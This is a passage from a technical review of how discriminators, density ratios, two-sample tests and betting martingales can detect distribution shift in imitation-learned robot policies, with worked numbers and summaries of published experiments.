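GAIL's reward is one of several functions of r that researchers have used. Fu and colleagues proposed another in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, added FAIRL and showed that each of these rewards leads the policy to minimise a different divergence. More recently, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose reward functions and kept those that trained the best policies. They call the resulting method DAIL. Here are the rewards, rewritten in terms of r:

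| Method | Reward | Divergence it reduces | Reward at r = 1/8 | At r = 1 | At r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + 1/r) | Jensen–Shannon | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| AIRL | −log r | KL, averaged over the policy's steps | 2.08 | 0 | −2.08 |
| FAIRL | (log r)/r | KL, averaged over the demonstrators' steps | −16.6 | 0 | 0.26 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −log(1 + r) | One without a common name | −0.12 | −0.69 | −2.20 |
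| DAIL | 1/((1 + r)(1 + r²)) | None | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

For the AIRL row, the average reward over the policy's own steps is −E_policy[log r], and E_policy[log r] is the KL divergence defined in the previous section. For FAIRL, the average reward is E_policy[(log r)/r]. By the reweighting identity, this equals E_demo[log r], which is minus the KL divergence in the other direction.

The two directions penalise different mistakes. AIRL's divergence becomes infinite if the policy visits a state that no demonstrator visits, while FAIRL's becomes infinite if the policy leaves out something the demonstrators do. FAIRL gives a small positive reward where the policy visits a state more often than the demonstrators do. This reward is zero at r = 1, peaks at 0.37 when r ≈ 2.7, and falls back towards zero as r grows further. A developer who plotted it as a drift score could therefore mistake an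 extreme state for a normal one, so any reuse of the discriminator should start from its logit.

The sign of the reward also has an effect that has nothing to do with imitation. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it by making episodes last longer. The heuristic reward is always negative, so the policy gains by ending episodes early. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks where falling over ends the episode, but that this advantage disappeared once they corrected for episode length. They conclude that the bias had driven much of the learning. (They describe the heuristic reward as a natural choice they had not met in the literature, although Ghasemipour and colleagues had given it as GAIL's own.)

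With the correction, AIRL's reward worked best for demonstrations from another trained policy, and GAIL's worked best for human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence such as Jensen–Shannon suits human data because a robot may be unable to match a person's behaviour exactly. But they had human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

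### An action ratio and a state ratio

The discriminator's ratio covers both where the policy goes and what it does there. Because the probability of a pair is the probability of the state times that of the action in it, Baram and colleagues can separate the two:

r(s,a) = r(s) · r(a|s),

where r(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, divided by the probability that a demonstrator does. The ideal discriminator's output is then

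D(s,a) = 1 / (1 + 1/(r(s) · r(a|s))).

(Baram and colleagues define both ratios the other way up, so their formula has the product itself in the denominator.)

A monitor of visited states needs only r(s), which can be large even when the joint ratio is 1. Suppose the policy visits tilted parts eight times as often as the demonstrators, so r(s) = 8. The demonstrators straighten the part in 80% of these steps and the policy in only 10%, and both press down in the rest. For straightening, the joint ratio is 8 × 0.1/0.8 = 1, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5, which does not reveal the shift in visited states. For pressing down, the joint ratio is 8 × 0.9/0.2 = 36.

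The developer can recover r(s) by averaging the inverse of the joint ratio over the policy's action probabilities, then inverting that average. This requires the policy to give nonzero probability to every action the demonstrators take. Here the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/36 = 0.125, so r(s) = 1/0.125 = 8. With continuous actions, the developer would average over actions sampled from the policy. Errors in the discriminator carry over into the estimate of r(s), and an action that the demonstrators favour but the policy almost never takes would make the estimate very noisy.

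*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) uses a simpler discriminator that leaves out actions, because some recordings contain no usable ones. A video of a person lifting a cup, for instance, shows the movement but not the forces. When D depends only on the state, the action probabilities in the discriminator's objective sum to one and drop out, leaving a comparison of how often the policy and the demonstrators visit each state. The ideal logit is then log r(s), the same quantity as in the monitoring problem, except that the numerator describes the policy during training.

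Matching the states also seems to matter most in imitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude from their experiments that it is the main reason adversarial methods outperform behavioral cloning. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only states trained policies almost as well as those also given actions. With human demonstrations, leaving out the actions worked better, perhaps because the robot had to make similar movements at a different speed.

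### Can a leftover discriminator serve as a monitor?

Adversarial imitation learning produces a discriminator as well as a policy, and the discriminator is no longer needed once training ends. Reusing it to monitor the deployed policy is appealing because it requires no extra training and already estimates a log density ratio from observations. It has also been trained on the policy's own errors, which may be missing from the demonstrations. For example, skilled demonstrators may never drop a part, whereas a policy in training may drop thousands. This option is available only for policies trained adversarially, because behavioral cloning does not produce a discriminator.

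The discriminator never had a fixed policy to compare with the demonstrators. Baram and colleagues point out that its training data change whenever the policy does, so it has to keep adapting. Many implementations also draw the policy's examples from a *replay buffer*, which stores pairs from earlier versions of the policy as well as the current one. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers worked best. Suppose the policy tilted the part in 20% of its steps early in training and in 0.5% at the end, the same as the demonstrators. If tilted parts make up 5% of the buffer, an ideal discriminator gives r = 10 for them, so the monitor would report severe drift on the first day even though the finished policy has a ratio of 1.

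Without old data, the discriminator has the opposite problem, because its task becomes harder as the policy improves (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). If the imitation becomes perfect, the ideal output is 0.5 for every pair, and *f-IRL* (2020) says this is why these methods do not recover a reward function. Such a discriminator gives every state the same score, so it can't react when some states become more common. If the gripper pads later wear smooth and tilted parts become eight times as frequent, the true ratio for those parts is 8, but the frozen discriminator's estimate is still 1 because it has no data on how often each state occurs in deployment.

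In practice, discriminators seem to end up between these extremes. Chirra and colleagues plotted the estimated log ratios of the pairs that policies visited while learning a simple version of Space Invaders. Many corresponded to values of r between 1 and 2.7, and a tail, which they associate with nearly random play, reached about 7.4. Random and skilled play probably differ by much more than a factor of seven in many states, so I would not trust these numbers as measurements of r, even if they rank the states sensibly.

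### Why useful rewards are not calibrated ratios

Developers often weaken the discriminator on purpose. If it separates the two sources almost perfectly, nearly everything the policy tries gets about the same poor reward, so it has little to learn from. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks to compare over 50 design choices, including seven ways of restraining the discriminator. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify differences between its inputs, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, did only slightly worse, but at extreme settings. The best dropout rates removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units at random during training.

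These restraints distort the ratio. With a limit of 1 on every layer, which Orsini and colleagues used, and with common activation functions, the logits of two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs. Suppose demonstrated positions follow N(0,1) and the policy's follow N(3,1). The true log ratio is 3x − 4.5, so r is 90 at x = 3. A discriminator with its boundary in the right place but a slope of at most 1 would estimate r at no more than about 4.5 there.

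Some discriminators also train very slowly. When Orsini and colleagues used no regularization inside the discriminator network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. They suspect that the low rate acts as a regularizer. On the four easiest tasks, policies learned very well without explicit regularization, so a discriminator left over from training is not always this distorted. But regularization, smaller networks and lower learning rates helped more with human demonstrations than with machine-generated ones, and demonstrations for real robots usually come from people.

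The reward functions that Chirra and colleagues discovered suggest that training requires little precision in the density ratio. They trained a policy on Space Invaders with each of 200 candidate functions and measured how far its behaviour was from the demonstrator's. The best candidate reduced this distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also did well on other games and on simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median score on the robots. Its reward is almost zero once the ratio r exceeds about 6, so a policy learns practically nothing from the difference between a ratio of 8 and one of 80. This shows that a discriminator can be good enough for training without being accurate at high ratios. It doesn't show that the underlying ratios were wrong, because Chirra and colleagues trained the discriminator in the usual way and changed only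 how the ratio becomes a reward.

A discriminator may also have learned the wrong features. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes how this problem worsens during training. At first, the policy's clumsy movements distinguish it from the demonstrators, but as its movements improve, the discriminator relies more on irrelevant differences. If the demonstrations took place in the morning and the policy practised in the afternoon, the final discriminator might depend mainly on shadows. As a monitor, it would raise an alarm every afternoon and miss a dropped part in the morning. The paper found that discriminators do use such differences and that this harms the policy. It proposes choosing sets of observations that differ only in irrelevant features and penalising the discriminator for telling them apart.

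A developer could instead start from the old discriminator. They would freeze the policy, record new rollouts, and continue training the discriminator on those rollouts and the demonstrations, without the restraints. They could then calibrate it like any other classifier. This removes the effects of the replay buffer and the moving policy, and perhaps keeps some of what the network learned about errors. But it requires most of the work of training a new classifier, and the shadows would still be a problem if the new rollouts also took place in the afternoon.

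### Offline methods with fixed data

*Offline* imitation learning trains a policy only on existing recordings. It often combines a few good demonstrations with a larger, mixed collection of unknown quality. A discriminator trained to tell the two collections apart estimates their density ratio, which determines how much weight each mixed example gets in the policy's training. Because neither collection changes, the discriminator has a fixed target, and its accuracy doesn't fall toward chance as the policy improves.

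In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) name RelaxDICE as one of several methods that treat offline imitation as matching distributions of states and actions. Their method, DexDICE, uses safe demonstrations that may be slow, fast demonstrations that may be unsafe, and an unlabelled collection that contains both kinds along with other recordings. It trains one classifier to compare the safe demonstrations with the unlabelled data, and another to compare the fast ones with it.

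The safety classifier is the more relevant one for monitoring, because it only has to rank state-action pairs. Let q be a pair's density in the unlabelled data divided by its density in the safe demonstrations. If a share η of the unlabelled data is safe, then

unsafe density / safe density = (q − η)/(1 − η).

For example, with η = 0.6 and q = 3, the pair is 2.4/0.4 = 6 times as common in unsafe behaviour as in safe behaviour. Developers rarely know η, but a higher q always means a higher unsafe-to-safe ratio. DexDICE therefore sets a threshold on q that rejects about 1% of the safe demonstrated pairs, and trains a policy to resemble the fast demonstrations within the remaining region.

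Seo, Shyn and colleagues prove that an ideal policy confined to this region avoids all unsafe pairs with high probability. The proof assumes that the safe demonstrations contain only safe pairs and that the classifier's largest error is small enough. The policy that DexDICE produces can leave the region, because it assigns some probability to every action. To make this less likely, the developer can keep using the classifier in deployment and replace each proposed action with one inside the region. This doesn't always work, since some states may have no acceptable action.

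With ten safe and ten fast demonstrations per task, DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks and had the highest score among the safe methods on 19 of them, including ties. A variant that matched the distribution of the safe demonstrations, instead of staying within their region, was safe on 32 tasks but had the highest score on only nine. DexDICE did less well with only two safe demonstrations, which are too few to locate the safe region reliably.

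In a test with a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. Behavioral cloning on the safe demonstrations succeeded in eight of ten and took more than twice as long. Another method that matched distributions also succeeded in eight, but came too close to an obstacle in 0.69% of its steps. Ten trials are too few to show that DexDICE succeeds more often than the other two methods.

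These fixed classifiers still don't estimate r for the deployed policy. They compare two sets of old recordings, so their training data doesn't reflect later changes such as a worn gripper. But the ranking might help a monitor recognise unsafe states if the old recordings contain similar ones.

### A discriminator that keeps learning after deployment

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, present RAIL, a framework that continues to train its discriminator during deployment. Training begins offline, with expert demonstrations and a supplementary set of worse ones. The discriminator estimates how expert-like each recorded action is, and the policy learns by behavior cloning, with each action weighted by its estimate.

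RAIL does detect distribution shift, but not with the discriminator. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the states in each collection and averages the two densities at the current state. If the average, which Yoon and Seo call κ, stays below 0.4 for more than 20 steps, RAIL concludes that the policy is no longer coping and starts an update:

1. Collect the states and actions from the period of the shift.
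2. Retrain the discriminator to tell the expert demonstrations from these new pairs, giving less weight to pairs from less familiar states.
3. Use the discriminator's output to weight the new pairs, and train the policy to imitate them accordingly.

After deployment, the discriminator thus selects which of the policy's own recent actions are worth repeating. Because of the weights, its logit is no longer a plain log ratio. Weighting a new pair by κ multiplies the policy's side of the odds by κ, so an ideal discriminator would yield κr instead of the density ratio r. At κ = 0.1 and r = 8 this is 0.8, and a state that the policy visits too often would appear to be one it visits too rarely. A developer could divide by κ to undo this, but Yoon and Seo also clip the discriminator's output to between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the implied ratio to 99 before that correction.

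In the alarm, Yoon and Seo treat κ as a number between 0 and 1, but the density of a bell curve has no fixed upper limit and depends on the units. For a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the peak density is about 4 per metre, or 0.004 per millimetre. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore mean something different on another robot, or on the same robot after a change of units. A density ratio doesn't have this problem because the units cancel.

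Yoon and Seo tested RAIL on four simulated walking and running robots, adding random noise to the states to create a shift. Before any learning in deployment, RAIL's policies coped better with noise than plain cloning. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the hopper scored about 95 with either method when there was no noise. At the highest noise level, it scored 62 with RAIL and 10 with cloning. RAIL's score of 62 depended on supplementary data that included worse demonstrations, some of them random. When the supplementary data contained only a mixture of medium and expert behaviour, RAIL scored 13 at the same noise level.

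In deployment, RAIL and GAIL both improved as they continued to learn, while a policy that imitated all its own actions got worse. RAIL did better than GAIL overall, and its scores varied less from episode to episode on three of the four robots, but more on the four-legged one. Updating only after an alarm gave better overall results than updating all the time and cut training time by about 54%, which suggests that the alarm was useful for deciding when to learn. However, Yoon and Seo chose the threshold by trying values in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the best scores. They also did not report how many shifts the alarm detected or how often it gave false alarms.

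## How is an estimated ratio turned into an alarm?

An estimated density ratio gives a number for every state, which the developer has to turn into a yes-or-no alarm that someone has to act on. Before setting a threshold, the developer has to decide what the alarm should mean.

### Unusual states and changed distributions

An alarm can mean that the current state is unusual. The developer compares r̂(s) with a threshold at every step, so the arm can stop almost at once. With a threshold of 5, the arm stops whenever a part tilts on the rim, since r is 8 there. The developer can set a conformal threshold using the scores of held-out normal rollouts.

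An alarm can also mean that the distribution of states has changed, which no single state can show. The demonstrators tilted the part in one step out of 200, so one tilted part is no evidence that tilting has become more common. The distribution can change without producing any unusual state. If every part now arrives near the left edge of its usual range, each image looks normal on its own.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, draw the same distinction and design their method only for changes in the distribution. They intend the alarm for decisions between episodes, such as whether to improve the robot's software, not for stopping a robot mid-task. The alarm can still come before any failure. In their example, a bolt slowly loosens but holds until it suddenly falls out. The success rate would stay the same until then, but the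 robot's inputs might change earlier.

### Choosing the reference sample

To detect a change, the developer needs a *reference sample*, the data that count as normal. If the demonstrations are the reference, the test will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed since deployment began, because an imperfect policy differs from its demonstrators from the first day. For example, if the policy tilts the part in 4% of steps and the demonstrators did so in 0.5%, the test will report that difference once it has enough data. Even if a classifier could tell the policy's states from the demonstrators' with only 51% accuracy, about 27,000 independent states would be enough to detect the difference 95% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

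The alternative is to use *validation rollouts*, the episodes that the developer recorded when approving the policy. The policy's ordinary errors then appear in both collections, so they cancel in the ratio. If tilted parts still make up 4% of the steps, the ratio to the validation rollouts is 1. If the gripper pads wear smooth and the share rises to 12%, the ratio is 3. The same change would raise the ratio to the demonstrations from 8 to 24. The weighted error rate still requires the demonstrations, because only they contain the correct actions.

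Anything missing from the validation rollouts, such as afternoon light, will look like a change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured this effect for classifiers that screen prompts to language models. The monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare recent classifier scores with a reference set. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those used for calibration, but 23.4% on harmless prompts from five different sources. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

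The reference sample also has to be large enough. In another of Leong's tests, 30% of the prompts changed. The monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores, and in all 10 with a reference of 500.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference that moves forward in time, so that harmless drift doesn't set off alarms. For a robot, this could hide slow wear, because each week would look much like the one before. A developer who uses a moving reference should also keep the original validation rollouts for comparison.

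### Fitting the classifier once or repeatedly

A classifier fitted once can score every new state immediately, but it detects only the difference it was trained on. Suppose the developer fitted it when the policy pulled 0.5 mm to the right, so that log r̂ = 0.5x − 0.125. If the positions later shift left and centre on −3, the true ratio at x = −3 is 90, but the classifier still gives 0.2, so heavily overvisited positions look rare. Its output is arbitrary on states that neither training sample contains, such as a part on the floor.

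Refitting the classifier on each new window of deployed data, such as the last 50 episodes, avoids this problem because the classifier can learn whatever difference is now present. But the developer gets no result until the window is full, and has to split the window's data between training and testing. A shorter window reacts faster but gives noisier results.

A discriminator left over from adversarial training is a fixed classifier too. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, warn that a discriminator trained alongside an image generator may have overfitted to that generator's artefacts. They train a fresh classifier on new data to compare generated images with real ones.

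### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test has five steps, given here for a robot:

1. Label the reference states 0 and the deployed states 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them, and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how probable such a high accuracy would be if the two distributions were the same, and sound the alarm if the probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

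If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the number of correct labels on n test states behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The standard deviation of the accuracy is therefore 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points for n = 100. The alarm sounds if the classifier labels at least 59 of the 100 states correctly.

The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Let ε be the amount by which the classifier's accuracy exceeds one half. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximation

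power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve below y, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. For two bell curves whose means are 0.5 standard deviations apart, the best accuracy is about 60%, so ε is 0.099. With n = 100, the fraction is (0.99 − 0.82)/0.49 = 0.34, and the power is 63%. Here are the values for other gaps and sample sizes:

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Best accuracy | Power with 100 test states | With 400 | With 1,600 |
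|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 26% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 69% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the gap is half as large, the developer needs about four times as many test states. A real classifier will be less accurate than the best possible one. More training data improves it but leaves fewer states for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between the classifier's accuracy and the size of the test set.

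Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier is. A position just to the right of the boundary counts as much as one 3 mm beyond it, although the second is much stronger evidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead bases the test on the classifier's probabilities. In the example with a gap of 0.5, suppose 50 of the 100 test states are reference states and 50 are deployed states. Comparing the two groups' average logits would detect the difference about 80% of the time with an ideal classifier, compared with 63% for accuracy.

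A classifier's accuracy on its training data would be misleading because of overfitting. Leong randomly split 500 examples from a single unchanged source, with 768 features each, into two groups. A logistic regression trained to tell the groups apart reached 94% accuracy on its training data but ranked held-out examples barely better than chance.

A significant result may also reflect a difference that doesn't matter. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared generated images with real ones pixel by pixel, their tests almost always distinguished the two, however good the generated images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. They avoided this problem by comparing features from a network trained on natural photographs instead.

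### Keeping episodes together

The coin-toss calculation assumes that test states are independent, and frames from the same episode are not. Splitting the data by whole episodes keeps near-copies of training frames out of the test set, but the developer must also avoid counting each frame as a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose the classifier relies on the position of the peg, which stays the same throughout an episode, so it gives all 200 frames of an episode the same label. If it labels seven of ten test episodes correctly, it gets 1,400 of 2,000 frames right, which would be practically impossible by luck if each frame were an independent guess. But the classifier effectively makes only one guess per episode, and random guessing would get seven or more of ten episodes right 17% of the time.

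A *permutation test* shows which accuracies to expect if nothing has changed. The developer keeps the trained classifier, shuffles the labels among whole test episodes so that all frames in an episode share a label, and recalculates the accuracy. After a thousand shuffles, the alarm sounds if the real accuracy is higher than 95% of the shuffled accuracies. With only three test episodes from each collection, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so about 5% of shuffles would match even a perfect score by luck.

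Luo and colleagues take one random image from each episode, because several unusual images from the same episode may be no stronger evidence of a shift than a single one.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A deployed robot needs monitoring for months, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the developer runs an independent test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 95% after 60 days. A stricter threshold would help, but to set it, the developer would have to know in advance how many tests there will be.

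Leong simulates 50 streams with no shift, runs the monitor on them, and sets the alarm threshold so that only 3% would trigger an alarm. On separate runs without a shift, four classifiers had false-alarm rates between 2.0% and 9.5%. Fifty streams are too few to set the threshold precisely, and the calibration covers only the stream length that Leong simulated.

*Testing by betting* does not require fixing the length. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) describes it as a game with toy money. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new observation, bets that the observation will differ from the reference in a particular way. A successful bet multiplies the stake by more than 1, and an unsuccessful one by less than 1. The rules make the game fair if nothing has changed, so the expected stake after the next bet equals the current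 stake. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

In a fair game where the stake starts at 1 and can't become negative, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, a player who stopped at 100 would finish with more than 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore check the stake after every episode and sound the alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

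The monitor can base each bet on all past observations, but it must place the bet before it receives the next observation. Otherwise, it could always pick the winning side, and the stake would grow even if the distribution had not changed.

### Recency prediction

Luo and colleagues base their bets on a network's guesses about which of two images is newer. Before deployment, they set aside some of the reference images and train a small network to make these guesses. After each new episode, they give the network a random image from the episode and a random one from the set-aside images. If the distribution has not changed, the two images are interchangeable, so the guess is correct with probability one half, however good the network is.

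The new image then joins the training data, and the network trains a little further before the next guess. This update took less than two seconds on a laptop in the aircraft tests, and it lets the network learn about a shift absent from its original training data.

After n guesses, S of them correct, the stake is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

A correct guess therefore multiplies the stake by 2e/(1 + e) = 1.46, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e) = 0.54. These average 1, so the game is fair. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 100, and the fastest way to get there is 13 correct guesses in a row.

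How quickly a weaker network raises an alarm depends on how fast the logarithm of the stake grows. A correct guess adds 0.38 to the logarithm and a wrong one subtracts 0.62, so the average change per episode is the network's accuracy minus 0.62. The stake therefore tends to grow only if the accuracy is above 62%.

Suppose the reference and deployed positions follow bell curves 0.5 standard deviations apart. The best guess is that the position further to the right is the newer one, which is correct 63.8% of the time. With the fixed bet of Luo and colleagues, the logarithm of the stake grows by only 0.018 per episode on average. It has to reach log 100 = 4.6, so the alarm takes roughly 250 episodes. This bet is too large here because it is ideal for an accuracy of 73%. The best bet for 63.8% would multiply the stake by 2 × 0.638 = 1.28 after a correct guess and by 2 × 0.362 = 0.72 after a wrong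 one, and would take about 120 episodes. At 60% accuracy, the stake tends to shrink under the fixed bet, so the alarm may never come. A developer could instead set each bet from the network's accuracy on earlier guesses, and the game would remain fair.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The reference images came from mornings and afternoons, and the deployed ones from evenings that grew darker. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.5 episodes on average, close to the minimum of 13, so the network's predictions must have been correct nearly every time. An earlier betting method, which scores how far each image is from its nearest neighbours in the data, took 161 episodes and missed the shift in 34 trials. When it used features from a trained network instead of raw images, it took 37 episodes and missed the shift in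 one trial.

When the camera angle changed, recency prediction detected the shift in all 100 trials, taking 21.8 episodes on average. With no shift, it raised 2 false alarms in 300 trials, within the guaranteed limit of 1%.

The second robot was a *free-flyer*, a small vehicle that floats on a granite table to imitate a spacecraft. It had to dock with a printed target, and Luo and colleagues stuck one more white strip over the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21, before the robot's first failure at episode 30. The earlier betting methods gave no alarm before the failure.

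Both robots used conventional feedback controllers, not ones learned by imitation, and a trained network estimated the position from images. Every shift was a change in the environment. The method needs only images from successive episodes, so a developer could apply it to a cloned policy, but these results don't show how well it would detect policy-induced drift.

### Betting with a fixed classifier

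The multiplier can be the density ratio r(s) itself. It averages 1 over the reference states, so multiplying the stake by r(s) for one state from each new episode is a fair game if nothing has changed. For a gap of 0.5, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.125 per deployed state on average, and the alarm goes off after a little under 40 episodes. This is faster than recency prediction because the multiplier reflects the strength of the evidence, but the developer must know the ratio before the drift occurs.

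Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* adds up log ratios in the same way until the sum crosses a threshold. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, use it to classify videos and other sequences from as few frames as possible. They found that the summed log ratios estimated by neural networks level off when the true values are large. Weight decay and some common ways of normalising a network's inner layers made this worse. Increasing the training set from 80,000 to a million simulated sequences didn't help, so the problem is different from the density chasm. It probably matters less for an alarm at 100, since the summed log ratio only has to reach 4.6.

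Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, bet with a classifier's labels instead. They first train one classifier on examples of normal operation and of each known fault, which for the robot arm might be worn gripper pads and a knocked camera. In deployment, the classifier labels each new observation. Once a fault has become the most frequent label, the stake grows whenever that label appears and shrinks whenever the label is "normal".

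The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the classifier labels normal observations "normal" more often than anything else. To detect a fault reliably, the classifier must also give that fault its correct label more often than any other. The time to an alarm depends on how much more often the classifier gives the fault its correct label than the label "normal". If it labels observations of worn pads "worn pads" 45% of the time and "normal" 35% of the time, the gap is 10 points. With a gap of 5 points, the alarm would take about four times as long.

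With enough observations, the most frequent label is the correct one, so the test can raise an alarm and suggest a cause. But the test works only for faults the developer has recorded, because a new kind of fault could receive any label, including "normal". The guarantee also fails if afternoon light makes normal images look more like those from a knocked camera.

### Changes that come late

In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the shift started as soon as monitoring did. In a real deployment, months may pass before a shift, and the stake shrinks during that time. With the fixed bet, its logarithm falls by an average of 0.12 per quiet episode. After 100 quiet episodes, the stake is about 0.000006, and the alarm requires 44 correct guesses in a row instead of 13. After 1,000, it requires more than 300.

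One solution is to start a new game with a stake of 1 at every observation and add up all the stakes. The old stakes may be close to zero when the change comes, but the recent ones are not. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the sum keeps receiving new stakes and will eventually reach any threshold. With a threshold of 100, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 observations, so a developer who wants at least 1,000 episodes between false alarms on average has to set the threshold at 1,000.

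Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, combine this idea with a classifier that they refit at every step:

1. Estimate when a change may have happened, using only past observations.
2. Train a classifier to separate the observations before that point from those after it.
3. Score the next observation with this classifier, and subtract the average score of a *calibration set* recorded before monitoring began.
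4. Increase the stakes if the difference is positive, and reduce them if it is negative.

Monitors that learned in this way generally gave earlier alarms than monitors with a fixed score. In a stream of restaurant reviews where the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the fastest learned monitor used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether the review mentions the atmosphere. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the true change was surprisingly slow. In a stream of clinical notes, a software update changed the overall structure of the text, and a classifier that used general-purpose numerical features did better than one that used proposed questions. Zhou and colleagues did not test robots, but their results suggest that a developer doesn't have to predict the kind of drift to detect it quickly.

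### When the baseline is an estimate

These games are fair only if the monitor subtracts the correct average. Zhou and colleagues estimate this average from the calibration set, so their false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large set. In their experiments, 30 calibration observations were enough to control false alarms. The classifier must not train on the calibration set, because its scores on that set would then give a biased baseline.

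A small error in the baseline compounds with every bet. If the baseline is 0.02 too low and the monitor bets half its stake, the average multiplier is 1.01 instead of 1. After 500 observations, the expected stake is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145, even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Betting with an estimated density ratio has the same problem if r̂ averages 1.01 over the reference states.

Leong simulated streams of 500 scores with no shift and ran a betting test on them with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%. When the test used the true average, the false-alarm rate was between 0.0% and 0.8%, depending on the classifier. When it estimated the average from 500 scores, the rate was between 1.0% and 4.5%, and with 2,000 scores it was between 0.2% and 2.2%. All these rates are within the limit, but when the average is estimated, the test no longer guarantees that the rate will stay within the limit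 in longer streams.

Recency prediction has an advantage here because the probability of a correct guess is one half by symmetry, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Strictly, this holds only if every guess uses a fresh reference image. Luo and colleagues draw at random from a fixed set, so an image can appear more than once. If that set is slightly darker than usual, a network that associates brightness with recency will be right a little more than half the time, and the error will recur in every bet. They had 2 false alarms in 300 trials, so the effect was probably small.

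The guarantee also makes detection somewhat slower. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a simulated threshold needed 27.5 observations on average to detect a sudden shift, while the betting test needed 35.7. If a robot goes back for inspection after every 500 episodes, a threshold simulated for that length may therefore be the better choice. A betting test is more useful when nobody knows how long the robot will stay in service.

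## How do density-ratio signals compare with the detectors tested on robot policies?

The alarms in the previous section go off when the states a policy visits have changed. Most monitors tested on imitation-learned robot policies instead predict whether the current episode will fail, and hardly any of them use a density ratio. The closest thing to a direct test seems to be FIRE (Failure Identification to Reduce Expert burden), which Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) introduced in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*.

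### A discriminator that predicts failures

FIRE begins with a policy cloned from 15 or 50 demonstrations. After running the policy for about 125 episodes, FIRE trains a discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, as in adversarial imitation learning, but uses the discriminator only to decide when to stop the robot. The robot stops once the discriminator has attributed β pairs in a row to the policy. If the training batches contain equal numbers of pairs from both sources, this means the estimated joint ratio r(s,a) has stayed above 1 for β steps.

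A person then decides whether the policy was about to fail. If it was, the person steers the robot out of trouble, and the corrections join the expert data. If it wasn't, β increases by 1, so the next alarm requires a longer run. If the person has to step in without an alarm, β falls by 3. β starts at 20, which is two seconds of movement.

Ablett and colleagues tested FIRE on three simulated tasks: pushing one block up to another, putting a cylinder on a coaster, and putting a long block on a plate. At three points during training, they ran the current policy for 200 episodes without interrupting it and checked how well the discriminator predicted the failures. Its predictions were better than chance in most cases but did not consistently improve as the data grew. They also trained ten policies on the same demonstrations and used disagreement among them as a warning. Each method was better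 in some cases, and combining them, so that a warning from either one raised the alarm, gave at least reasonable results.

The alarm was slow. On average, the discriminator's outputs separated failed from successful episodes only when β was at least 30, 35 or 50, depending on the task. Episodes lasted 70 or 80 steps, so even if the trouble began at the first step, the alarm would come about halfway through.

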